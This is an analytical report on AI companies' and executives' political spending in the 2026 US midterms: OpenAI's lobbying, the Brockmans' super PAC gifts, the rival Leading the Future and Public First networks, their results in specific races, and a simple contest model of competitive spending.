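OpenAI spends its own money on lobbying, and more each year. The quarterly filings listed by Ithildin add up to $1.76 million for 2024. The total for 2025 was $2.99 million, including the $890,000 that OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists for the last quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a spending record in the first quarter of 2026 and another in the second.

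| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.0 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | about $1.5 million (estimate) |

The third-quarter estimate is based on *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog. The paper puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter. The table assumes that OpenAI's spending grew at the same rate. Reports for the fourth quarter are due in January 2027.

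These sums are modest for the industry. Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the second quarter, five times as much as OpenAI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). But OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

The filings reveal little about what OpenAI asked for. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, the company named four lobbyists and said they had contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the departments of Commerce and Labor. It listed subjects such as "artificial intelligence" and "copyright", but did not name a bill or state a position. The June post suggests judging OpenAI by what it does in public, but readers cannot do that from these reports.

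### A ballot measure in California

OpenAI also paid for a political campaign in California over a proposed law on children and chatbots. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the subject sponsored by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety. The next month, the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to enact what the veto had blocked, and OpenAI responded with its own, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

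CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some kinds of AI system. Each initiative contained a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter initiative without persuading anyone to vote against it, as long as its own got more "yes" votes.

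The two sides merged their initiatives on 9 January 2026. The joint measure would require companies to check users' ages, give parents control over their children's use of AI and prohibit advertising aimed at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It would also restrict chatbots that simulate romance with children or make them emotionally dependent. The merged text dropped a clause that would have let families sue large AI companies, according to MEXC, a weak source. If that is right, the merger was valuable to OpenAI, because lawsuits could cost it far more than a ballot campaign. Two California groups objected that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

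There is good evidence that OpenAI funded this campaign. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form its operating company filed with the state in January, links the company to a committee with "sponsored by OpenAI" in its name. The amount is less certain. Wikipedia reports a pledge of $10 million and describes OpenAI as the committee's only funder as of April 2026. MEXC cites two people with knowledge of the deal who said OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million.

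In June, a few months after it began funding a ballot committee, OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns". This is accurate if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns, as most readers would assume in a post about super PACs and the midterms. It is literally false, though, because an effort to pass a ballot measure is also a political campaign. OpenAI probably did not intend to hide the committee, since it had announced its support for the measure in January and was named on the state filing. But it should have mentioned what was probably its largest political expense in a post meant to explain how it advocates for its policies.

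The same post criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. A "coalition" with a single corporate funder comes close to that. In OpenAI's defence, Common Sense Media was a real partner with a long record on the issue, and anyone who looked up the committee would have found the sponsor.

The ballot campaign fits Lehane's argument about control. OpenAI helped shape the measure and sponsored the committee itself, so it did not have to trust another group's strategists. The ban on donations by contractors applies only to federal elections, so it did not prevent OpenAI from funding the campaign.

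### The Brockmans' gifts

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna spent far more on the midterms than OpenAI did. They gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and another $25 million to Leading the Future. Together, these gifts are about six times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. *OpenAI*, a page where the AI newsletter Transformer tracks donations by the company's staff, lists $12.5 million to Leading the Future under Greg's name, so the other half was probably given in Anna's.

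Leading the Future said the couple would give it another $25 million in 2026. That would have brought their promised total for the network to $50 million, the figure given in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). With the MAGA Inc. gift, the total would have been $75 million.

Brockman described his support for Leading the Future as personal. Judging by the recipients of his money, he wanted the federal government, not the states, to write the rules for AI. Leading the Future campaigned for a national framework in place of state laws, and Trump had signed an executive order in 2025 meant to stop states from making their own. Brockman also had other reasons to want the president's goodwill, since the administration bought OpenAI's products and could delay its releases. If he hoped that $25 million would prevent delays, it did not entirely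 work. Axios reported in July 2026 that the government had delayed OpenAI's latest model.

The second gift to Leading the Future did not arrive in the first half of 2026. In February the network had told the New York Times that it expected the money by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In May Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), in Semafor, reports that on 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of the post in which the company distanced itself from the network.

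Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF [the network] keeps reflecting on the company" and that it had become a distraction for people there. He said he and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Brockman said this about a week after Altman told reporters that he didn't think he had plans to donate, and left himself about as much room to change his mind. The only reason he gave in the quoted passage was the effect on OpenAI. He did not say that the first $25 million had been a mistake, or that he now disagreed with the network about regulation.

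The New York Times made the message public on 30 September, five weeks before the election. The Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment. Campaign-finance filings had already shown that the money was late, but not that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to send it. Leading the Future probably benefited from the message staying private. A super PAC can influence politicians without buying an advertisement if they believe it has the money to attack them, and for most of the summer its opponents had reason to expect another $25 million.

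### Employees who gave to the other side

OpenAI's employees also donated, but far less, and mostly to candidates whom Leading the Future's donors would not have chosen. By the end of March 2026, federal filings listed 162 donations from OpenAI employees, totaling more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's employees had given nearly three times as much. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on AI safety.

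These totals are approximate. Donors state their own employer, and Transformer found that one person listed under OpenAI, with $17,500 in gifts, had left for Anthropic in 2024. Removing that person would cut the OpenAI figure by about 6%. The totals also omit gifts too small for campaigns to disclose.

Among candidates known for their views on AI, OpenAI employees gave the most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two Democrats running for the House. Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, and Wiener, a California state senator, led the effort to pass SB 53. Both state laws require more openness from the developers of advanced AI. By June, Transformer's tracker showed that OpenAI employees had given $53,050 to Wiener and $50,000 to Bores.

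That $103,050 came from eleven people, most of them researchers or engineers. Seven gave Bores the $7,000 maximum and seven gave Wiener the same amount, with five people giving the maximum to both. The gifts therefore show that a few well-paid technical staff felt strongly, but they are poor evidence of what the rest of the company thought.

The money was worth more to the candidates than its size suggests, because a campaign can spend direct contributions on staff, events or whatever message it chooses. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who now runs an AI-safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before they get help from outside groups. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, whose employees also gave to Bores and Wiener, so it is not a neutral observer.

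Leading the Future had paid for advertisements against Bores, so OpenAI employees who donated to him were opposing a network that their company's president, Brockman, had funded. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Most of this probably went to the groups, because direct gifts are capped. Pho and Waldron also write that Brockman "really didn't want" Bores to win. The evidence doesn't establish this, since Brockman had said he disagreed with some of the network's spending, and he may or may not have meant the spending against Bores.

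In July some OpenAI employees went further and together promised over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, Stan reports. Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future about 125 times as much. The employees' pledge was more useful as publicity than as funding, because it showed that people who build OpenAI's models were willing to pay to oppose a cause that its president supported.

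When news of Brockman's reversal came out, the Guardrails Alliance attributed it to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, a claim it had an interest in making. The employees' pooled money cannot have changed his mind, because they announced it in July and he had told staff in June that he had no plans to give more. Earlier complaints could have. Stan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees had criticised his donation as the leadership's attempt to block AI regulation. Since Brockman addressed his apology to staff and mentioned the distraction to them, internal pressure was very likely one of the main causes. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing was probably another.

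### Whether a president's gifts are separate from his company

OpenAI wrote in its June post that employees may donate to campaigns and political groups or advise them, and that when they do so they "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". It added that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any "visibility" into its operations.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that it applied the same rule to everyone. It did not stop researchers from funding Bores, and nobody treated their donations as OpenAI's policy. If a researcher's $7,000 donation is personal, a president's $25 million donation is too, in principle. A different rule would also have been hard to enforce because California law restricts employers' control over their employees' political activities. OpenAI's stated policy also differed somewhat from that of the Leading the Future network. In June 2026, OpenAI wanted national rules that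 built on state laws, while the network was campaigning against candidates who supported strict regulation, including the author of one of those laws.

Critics think the distinction is artificial. The Campaign Legal Center counts money from AI companies, their executives and their investors together, treating them as one small group with a shared interest in how the government regulates AI. This is a sensible way to measure the industry's influence, but it doesn't show who decided on a particular gift. It also hides conflicts within the group, because the total includes both Anthropic and Brockman, although they funded opposing sides.

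Transformer's article noted that Anthropic has a company PAC and OpenAI does not. A reader objected in the comments that this was misleading, because an Anthropic employee can give that PAC at most $5,000 a year, while the Brockmans had pledged 10,000 times as much to Leading the Future. The arithmetic is right, and the absence of a PAC is a poor guide to how much political money is connected with a company.

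The commenter also alleged that Brockman and Lehane had helped set up Leading the Future and continued to advise it. An online comment is weak evidence, but if the allegation were true, OpenAI could accurately claim to have no visibility into the network only by excluding what its president and its head of global affairs know.

The main difference between a donation from an OpenAI researcher and one from its president is what politicians can infer about the company. If an engineer gives $7,000 to a politician's opponent, the politician learns something about the engineer. But when a politician learns that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $25 million to a super PAC, he will reasonably suspect that the company shares Brockman's aims, because Brockman helps decide what it does. A disclaimer does not change that much, even if Brockman is sincere, because the politician still has to deal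 with OpenAI and cannot tell which of Brockman's views will affect its president's work.

Brockman's message is the best evidence that the separation failed in practice. He wrote that the network kept reflecting on the company, and OpenAI had needed to state publicly that the network did not speak for it. Legally the gifts were his and Anna's, and there is no sign that OpenAI reimbursed them, which would be a crime. But the gifts affected OpenAI's reputation, its relations with its staff and probably its influence in Washington, much as a company gift would have. They may also have done what the company could not legally do itself, because the ban on contractors' donations does not cover their executives.

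OpenAI's disclaimer and the public part of Brockman's message named only Leading the Future, not MAGA Inc., which received an equally large gift. The gift to MAGA Inc. raises a harder problem because it supported a sitting president whose administration was both OpenAI's customer and its regulator, while Leading the Future could only help elect people who might later write AI laws.

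## The rival AI spending networks and what their money achieved

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), a tally that Fortune published the day after the election. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists donations from the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir.

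Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, leaves most of the advertising to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By late October 2026 it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to each of those two groups, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat.

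Public First also has a separate PAC for each party, but it is built around a non-profit, Public First Action. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded this 501(c)(4), which does not have to name its donors. It gives money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which works with both.

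Some donors are known anyway. Dario Amodei gave his $1 million to Public First PAC. By the end of June, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given that PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. But most of the network's money came through the non-profit, so the network tells voters little about who pays for its advertisements, even though it campaigns for openness from AI companies.

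### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million in February, it complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said the non-profit had to spend both gifts on public education and policy work and could not use either to influence any candidate's election.

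The restriction makes less difference than it seems to. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June. Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic, so other donors gave at least $60 million. Koltai's article puts the non-profit's payments to its three super PACs at $24.3 million over the campaign, which the other donors could have covered in full. But without Anthropic, those donors would also have had to pay for the educational work.

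Anthropic did not pay for advertisements supporting candidates, but its money may have made it easier for Public First to buy them. Politics cannot be the main purpose of a 501(c)(4), so the more such a group spends on education, the more it can spend on elections without breaking the rule.

### Meta's groups

Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes two groups that Meta started in 2025, the American Technology Excellence Project and a California group whose initials spell the company's name. Meta later added Making Our Tomorrow, for Democrats in Illinois, and Forge the Future Project, for Republicans in Texas.

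Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, wrote that these last two would work on congressional races. This is probably wrong about Forge the Future Project. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows that the group reports its finances to the tax authorities, whereas a super PAC working on congressional races reports to the FEC. The group took in $2.8 million and spent $1.4 million in the first three months of 2026.

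When Meta launched the first group, Brian Rice, its vice-president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz. Leading the Future makes the same complaint but wants Congress to solve the problem, whereas Meta tried to elect state legislators who would not pass such laws. The congressional totals below leave out Meta's money.

### What the published totals count

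Estimates of how much these networks had to spend vary by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because some include money promised but not yet paid.

| Network | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $100 million | Commitments at its launch in August 2025 |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | The group's own total for the end of 2025 |
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million | Its own total for April 2026, including affiliated groups |
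| Leading the Future | More than $75 million | Money received, from federal filings, by June 2026 |
| Public First | More than $80 million | The non-profit's own total for June 2026 |
| Public First | $24.3 million | What the non-profit gave its super PACs, from federal filings |
| Meta's groups | $65 million | Planned spending on state elections |
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |

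The $140 million figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). OpenSecrets, a campaign-finance research group, calculated the $75 million figure from filings, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cites it.

OpenSecrets' lower total is the better guide to what Leading the Future could spend on federal elections. Koltai attributes $125 million to FEC filings, but that is hard to reconcile with the network's accounts. According to a WIRED report summarised in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Adding the $52 million it had paid out gives a little over $70 million, close to OpenSecrets' total. The other $50 million or so in Koltai's figure was probably money that donors had promised but not paid, such as the Brockmans'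 second $25 million, or money held by the network's own non-profit.

Leading the Future had more money, but it spent less than its rivals for much of the campaign. By late June, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections, while groups like Leading the Future had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of the $28 million went to a single candidate in Manhattan.

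### What they wanted from Congress

The networks disagreed mainly about whether federal AI rules should override state laws. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that it wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" for AI. Carson's group had fought attempts to override state laws.

Both sides qualified their positions on preemption. Carson said that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Anthropic similarly opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Vlasto denied opposing state laws in principle and pointed out that Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act.

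It supported only the final version, though. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then accepted the act but spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the act's co-author, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, CNBC reports.

Leading the Future and Public First disagree mainly about how strict a federal law must be before it replaces the states' laws. A weak national standard would suit Leading the Future's donors because it would remove stricter state rules. Public First would rather keep the state laws than trade them for a weak standard. Delay in Congress therefore helps Public First, as long as states keep legislating, and hurts Leading the Future. Rogelberg gives a somewhat different account, in which a slow Congress helps Leading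 the Future and a patchwork of state laws helps Anthropic and Public First. Inaction does prevent a strict federal law, but in 2026 Leading the Future was the network urgently asking for federal legislation.

Republican leaders in Congress were closer to its view. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said members of both parties objected to "preempting with nothing". The midterms could shift the result towards either position, so both networks paid for candidates in both parties.

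### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's donors funded both Think Big, which told Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which told Texas Republicans that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior".

The Gober advertisement came closest to the subject, praising his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won his primary.

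Leading the Future had good reason to avoid the subject of AI. In a March NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, so a candidate would gain little from an advertisement saying that AI investors supported him.

That doesn't explain why Public First, which had the more popular position, also ran advertisements about Trump. Its Republican arm praised Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm praised Colin Allred, both in Texas, in advertisements that appeared to support or criticise the president depending on the audience. The group probably did this because it wanted its candidates to win and voters cared more about other issues than about AI. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th, although it had risen faster than any other.

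The networks also aimed their spending more at politicians than at voters. A candidate knows who paid for the advertisements that helped her, even if viewers don't. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future warned politicians that it would attack anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First promised to defend them.

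### New York's 12th District

The two networks sent their clearest signals in a Manhattan House race. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat, which was so safely Democratic that the primary would in effect choose his successor. The two leading candidates, Bores from the East Side and Micah Lasher from the West Side, were both members of the State Assembly. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and had his endorsement. Other candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump.

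Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 for him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By primary day, 23 June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Sataua's figures. The race drew more than $40 million in outside money, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

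Other counts of Bores's support range from $13 million to $19 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the lowest figure, which covers only Public First, while the higher ones add other groups that wanted AI regulation. For example, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts the total at around $18 million by including a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded.

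Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came third with 11%. No AI group had spent heavily on Lasher, but a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million on him.

AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, but he lost. When Bloomberg's spending is included, Lasher benefited from about $18 million, with $8 million spent on attacks against Bores and $10 million on support for Lasher. Bores benefited from about the same amount. Outside money may therefore have had little net effect on which of the two leading candidates won, although it probably helped both gain a lead over the other candidates.

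The candidate Leading the Future had spent money against lost, but the winner, Lasher, was no friendlier to the group. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies", "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said this restraint suggested that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Calvin also told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash to them had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

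Calvin's explanation is too simple. The attacks made Bores better known, but he also had a great deal of money spent in his favour, and candidates in a crowded race often start in single digits because few voters have heard of them. He might have risen without the attacks. However, Public First's donors might have found him less attractive if Leading the Future had ignored him, in which case the attacks indirectly brought him his $15 million in support.

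The spending had mixed results as a warning to other politicians. After Bores's defeat, a politician deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill could conclude that it would bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also twice that in support. They could also conclude that a quieter supporter of the same law could win.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) was for or against Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records for The Intercept.

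### South Carolina's Senate race

The candidate the AI industry backed most heavily in a competitive general-election race was Darline Graham, the sitting Republican senator in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4,801,981 supporting her over the cycle, part of it on the primary, which went to a runoff. On 3 November she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat and a doctor, by 46.7% to 51.1%.

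Totals for this race also differ. Fortune's $4.8 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White, but her article *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) gives nearly $4.1 million. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $4.5 million and describes Graham as "taking in" the money, but the super PACs spent it on her behalf rather than giving it to her.

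Andrews used the slogan "Data Center Darline" to attack Graham's association with the industry. Her advertisements portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in promoting his data centre than in reducing the cost of living. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. On election night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan.

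The slogan probably hurt Graham, and the industry's support made it more believable. But her views on data centres were enough for the attack to work without any super PAC. The case that data centres decided the race is also weak, because Democrats took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas on the same night. If the party's national gains were worth more than 4.4 percentage points in South Carolina, Graham would have lost even without the slogan.

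### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) concluded in the TIME article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. White's early count looked even worse for the industry. By the next morning, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent, and the side the super PACs favoured had lost nine. They had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side.

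Most of that money came from crypto groups. The AI money in the races listed as losses in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds up to roughly $7 million, so crypto paid for about 90% of the $74.7 million. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep one Democrat, Sherrod Brown, from returning to the Senate from Ohio, and he won. That is about four-fifths of what AI super PACs spent on all federal races combined. Over the whole cycle, crypto accounts for $170 million of the $250 million total, according to White.

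The two industries also used their money differently. Nearly three-quarters of the combined total went to competitive races, mainly because of Ohio. AI groups mostly avoided competitive races after June. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and its network still had $34 million available. WIRED later put its general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

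Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, since a candidate in a close race has the most to lose from an unpopular ally. Leading the Future may also have wanted to keep some money in reserve, which would let it threaten members of the new Congress.

The record is clearer without crypto spending and with the two AI networks shown separately. The amounts below come from Sataua's and White's reports on races that were competitive in November.

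| Race | Network and the side it took | Amount | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost in November |
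| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

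Leading the Future and its ally spent about $6.2 million on these races, and only 4% of it helped the winner. Public First spent about $2.7 million, and roughly a third of it helped the winner. Each side spent in only four races, so one different result would change this comparison considerably.

Party explains the pattern better than AI policy does. The networks supported six Republicans in these races, and five lost. Public First's Republicans lost in Florida and Alabama even though the network backed the safeguards most voters said they wanted. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks took opposite sides, Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat, won.

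Smaller groups had similarly mixed results. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent a little over $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan, and all four lost. The Guardrails Alliance, to which some OpenAI employees pledged money, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, who lost in North Carolina.

Newsweek offers different evidence that voters punished politicians who supported the industry. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, from sceptic to "booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But this proportion is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for Republicans who won. By Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican in Congress leaned towards boosting data centres, so most of the losers would probably have been boosters even if voters had ignored AI.

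### How a high win rate can mislead

By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates in primaries. Of these, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections, so the network had won 96% of its decided races. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and won 91% of them, losing only with Bores.

A group can achieve a high win rate without changing any results. Suppose a super PAC supports 50 candidates, of whom 44 are favourites in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and six are in races that could go either way. If its money has no effect, it should expect about 43 wins in the safe seats and three in the close races, or 46 out of 50, a win rate of 92%.

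The super PAC's win rate would still be 86% if it lost all six close races, and 98% if it won them all. Its money could plausibly have affected only the 12 points between those rates, so a 92% win rate alone doesn't show whether the money had any effect.

The win rate also counts every race equally, however much the group spent on it. Suppose the group spends $100,000 on each safe seat and $2 million on each close race, and loses four of the six close ones. It could still advertise a 90% win rate, although it spent nearly half of its $16.4 million on races it lost.

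White reports that a spokesman for Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Tossing a coin in each competitive race would have produced about nine wins. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Public First's primary record has the same weakness. Its win rate was 91%, but of the about $20 million it had spent by early July, at least $13 million went to supporting Bores, the one candidate who lost. Leading the Future's 96% doesn't include its campaign against Bores. According to NOTUS, his defeat was one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, so its other wins were mostly in races its candidates were likely to win anyway. Kovacevich said that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who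 rarely lose.

Counting only competitive races, and counting dollars as well as candidates, is more informative. White's tracker does both. White's *Election results* defines a competitive race as one that forecasters rate a toss-up or leaning towards one party. This approach is still imperfect, because the forecasters may already have taken the super PACs' advertising into account.

### How the networks read the results

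Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That description fits South Carolina and Montana, but Public First also lost some of its own races, and its largest investment of the cycle had failed in June. Carson argued then that voters firmly favoured safeguards and that the political risk now lay in ignoring them. Polls support his claim about what voters want, but they provide less evidence that many people vote on the issue.

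Leading the Future judged its spending by a different standard. In July its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network's resources would let it keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By this standard, money in safe seats is not wasted, because a candidate who was always going to win will vote on AI bills for at least two years and may remember who helped her in the primary. White describes the same practice as a way to reward loyalty and inflate win rates. Both descriptions can be true. The network's supporters can reasonably say that a list of lost close races doesn't measure what the network set out to do, but they would still have to show that the winners vote differently because of the money.

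White writes that the crypto and AI industries' public statements after the election gave little sign that most of their money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. Altman was an exception, having said in October that the industry's spending was not working.

### Why the results cannot show what the money caused

Nobody knows how these elections would have gone without the advertisements. Graham lost by 4.4 points with $4.8 million spent to support her. Without that money, she might have lost by six points, in which case it helped but not enough, or by three, if the industry's support strengthened Andrews's slogan.

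Comparing many races does not solve this, because the networks chose where to spend. Spending looks effective when it goes to likely winners and useless or harmful when it goes to struggling allies. If a network did both, as American Mission may have done, its record would reflect how it picked candidates more than how well its advertisements worked.

A network could get better evidence by running its ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then comparing how people voted. Polls taken just before and after a large ad purchase would also help, although other news can affect them. Calvin's point about Bores's early polling is weak evidence of this kind because months passed between the low figure and the vote, and several groups were spending at once.

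Vote counts are even less useful for judging the spending's effect on lawmakers. AI super PACs spent money on 68 seats, but members of Congress in hundreds of others could see what happened to Bores and Graham. Leading the Future gained something in races where it spent nothing if some of those members dropped a strict AI bill for fear of an $8 million attack, though it also lost something if others decided that the industry's support was a liability. Crypto shows that such effects are possible. Fairshake's spending in the 2024 elections came before Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, though CNBC's account does not establish that the money caused the law to pass. For AI, the comparable evidence would be the bills that the new Congress writes from January 2027.

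## Whether to match rivals' money or change the rules

In June Altman defended his industry's donors on grounds of fairness, without claiming that their money was working. Much as governments defend their arms budgets, he argued in effect that rivals were spending against his side, which would lose if it alone held back, and that nobody should blame it for spending until a rule binds everyone. He would like to see such a rule.

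### A contest for a prize of 100

Economists often study this kind of rivalry with a model called a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied what interest groups waste in competing for government favours. Two companies, A and B, want different AI laws, and complete success would be worth 100 to either. Each gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A nets

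100 × x / (x + y) − x

Suppose B spends 25. If A spends 20, it gets 44.4 and nets 24.4. If it spends 25, it gets 50 and nets 25. If it spends 30, it gets 54.5 and nets 24.5. So A does best by spending 25 too, and since the two companies are alike, B does best by spending 25 when A does. In general, A should keep spending until one more dollar brings in only a dollar. When A spends x and B spends y, an extra dollar brings A 100y/(x + y)². If both spend the same amount, this becomes 100/(4x), which equals 1 when x is 25.

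The companies have now spent 50 between them to split the prize evenly. If neither spends, they can still split it, and each nets 50. But without a rule this won't last, because A could then spend 1, take the whole prize and net 99.

Now suppose a law caps spending at 5. Each company would like to spend more, since it does best by spending about 17 when its rival spends 5. Both therefore spend 5, and each gets 50 and nets 45.

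| Situation | A spends | B spends | A gets | A nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Neither spends | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
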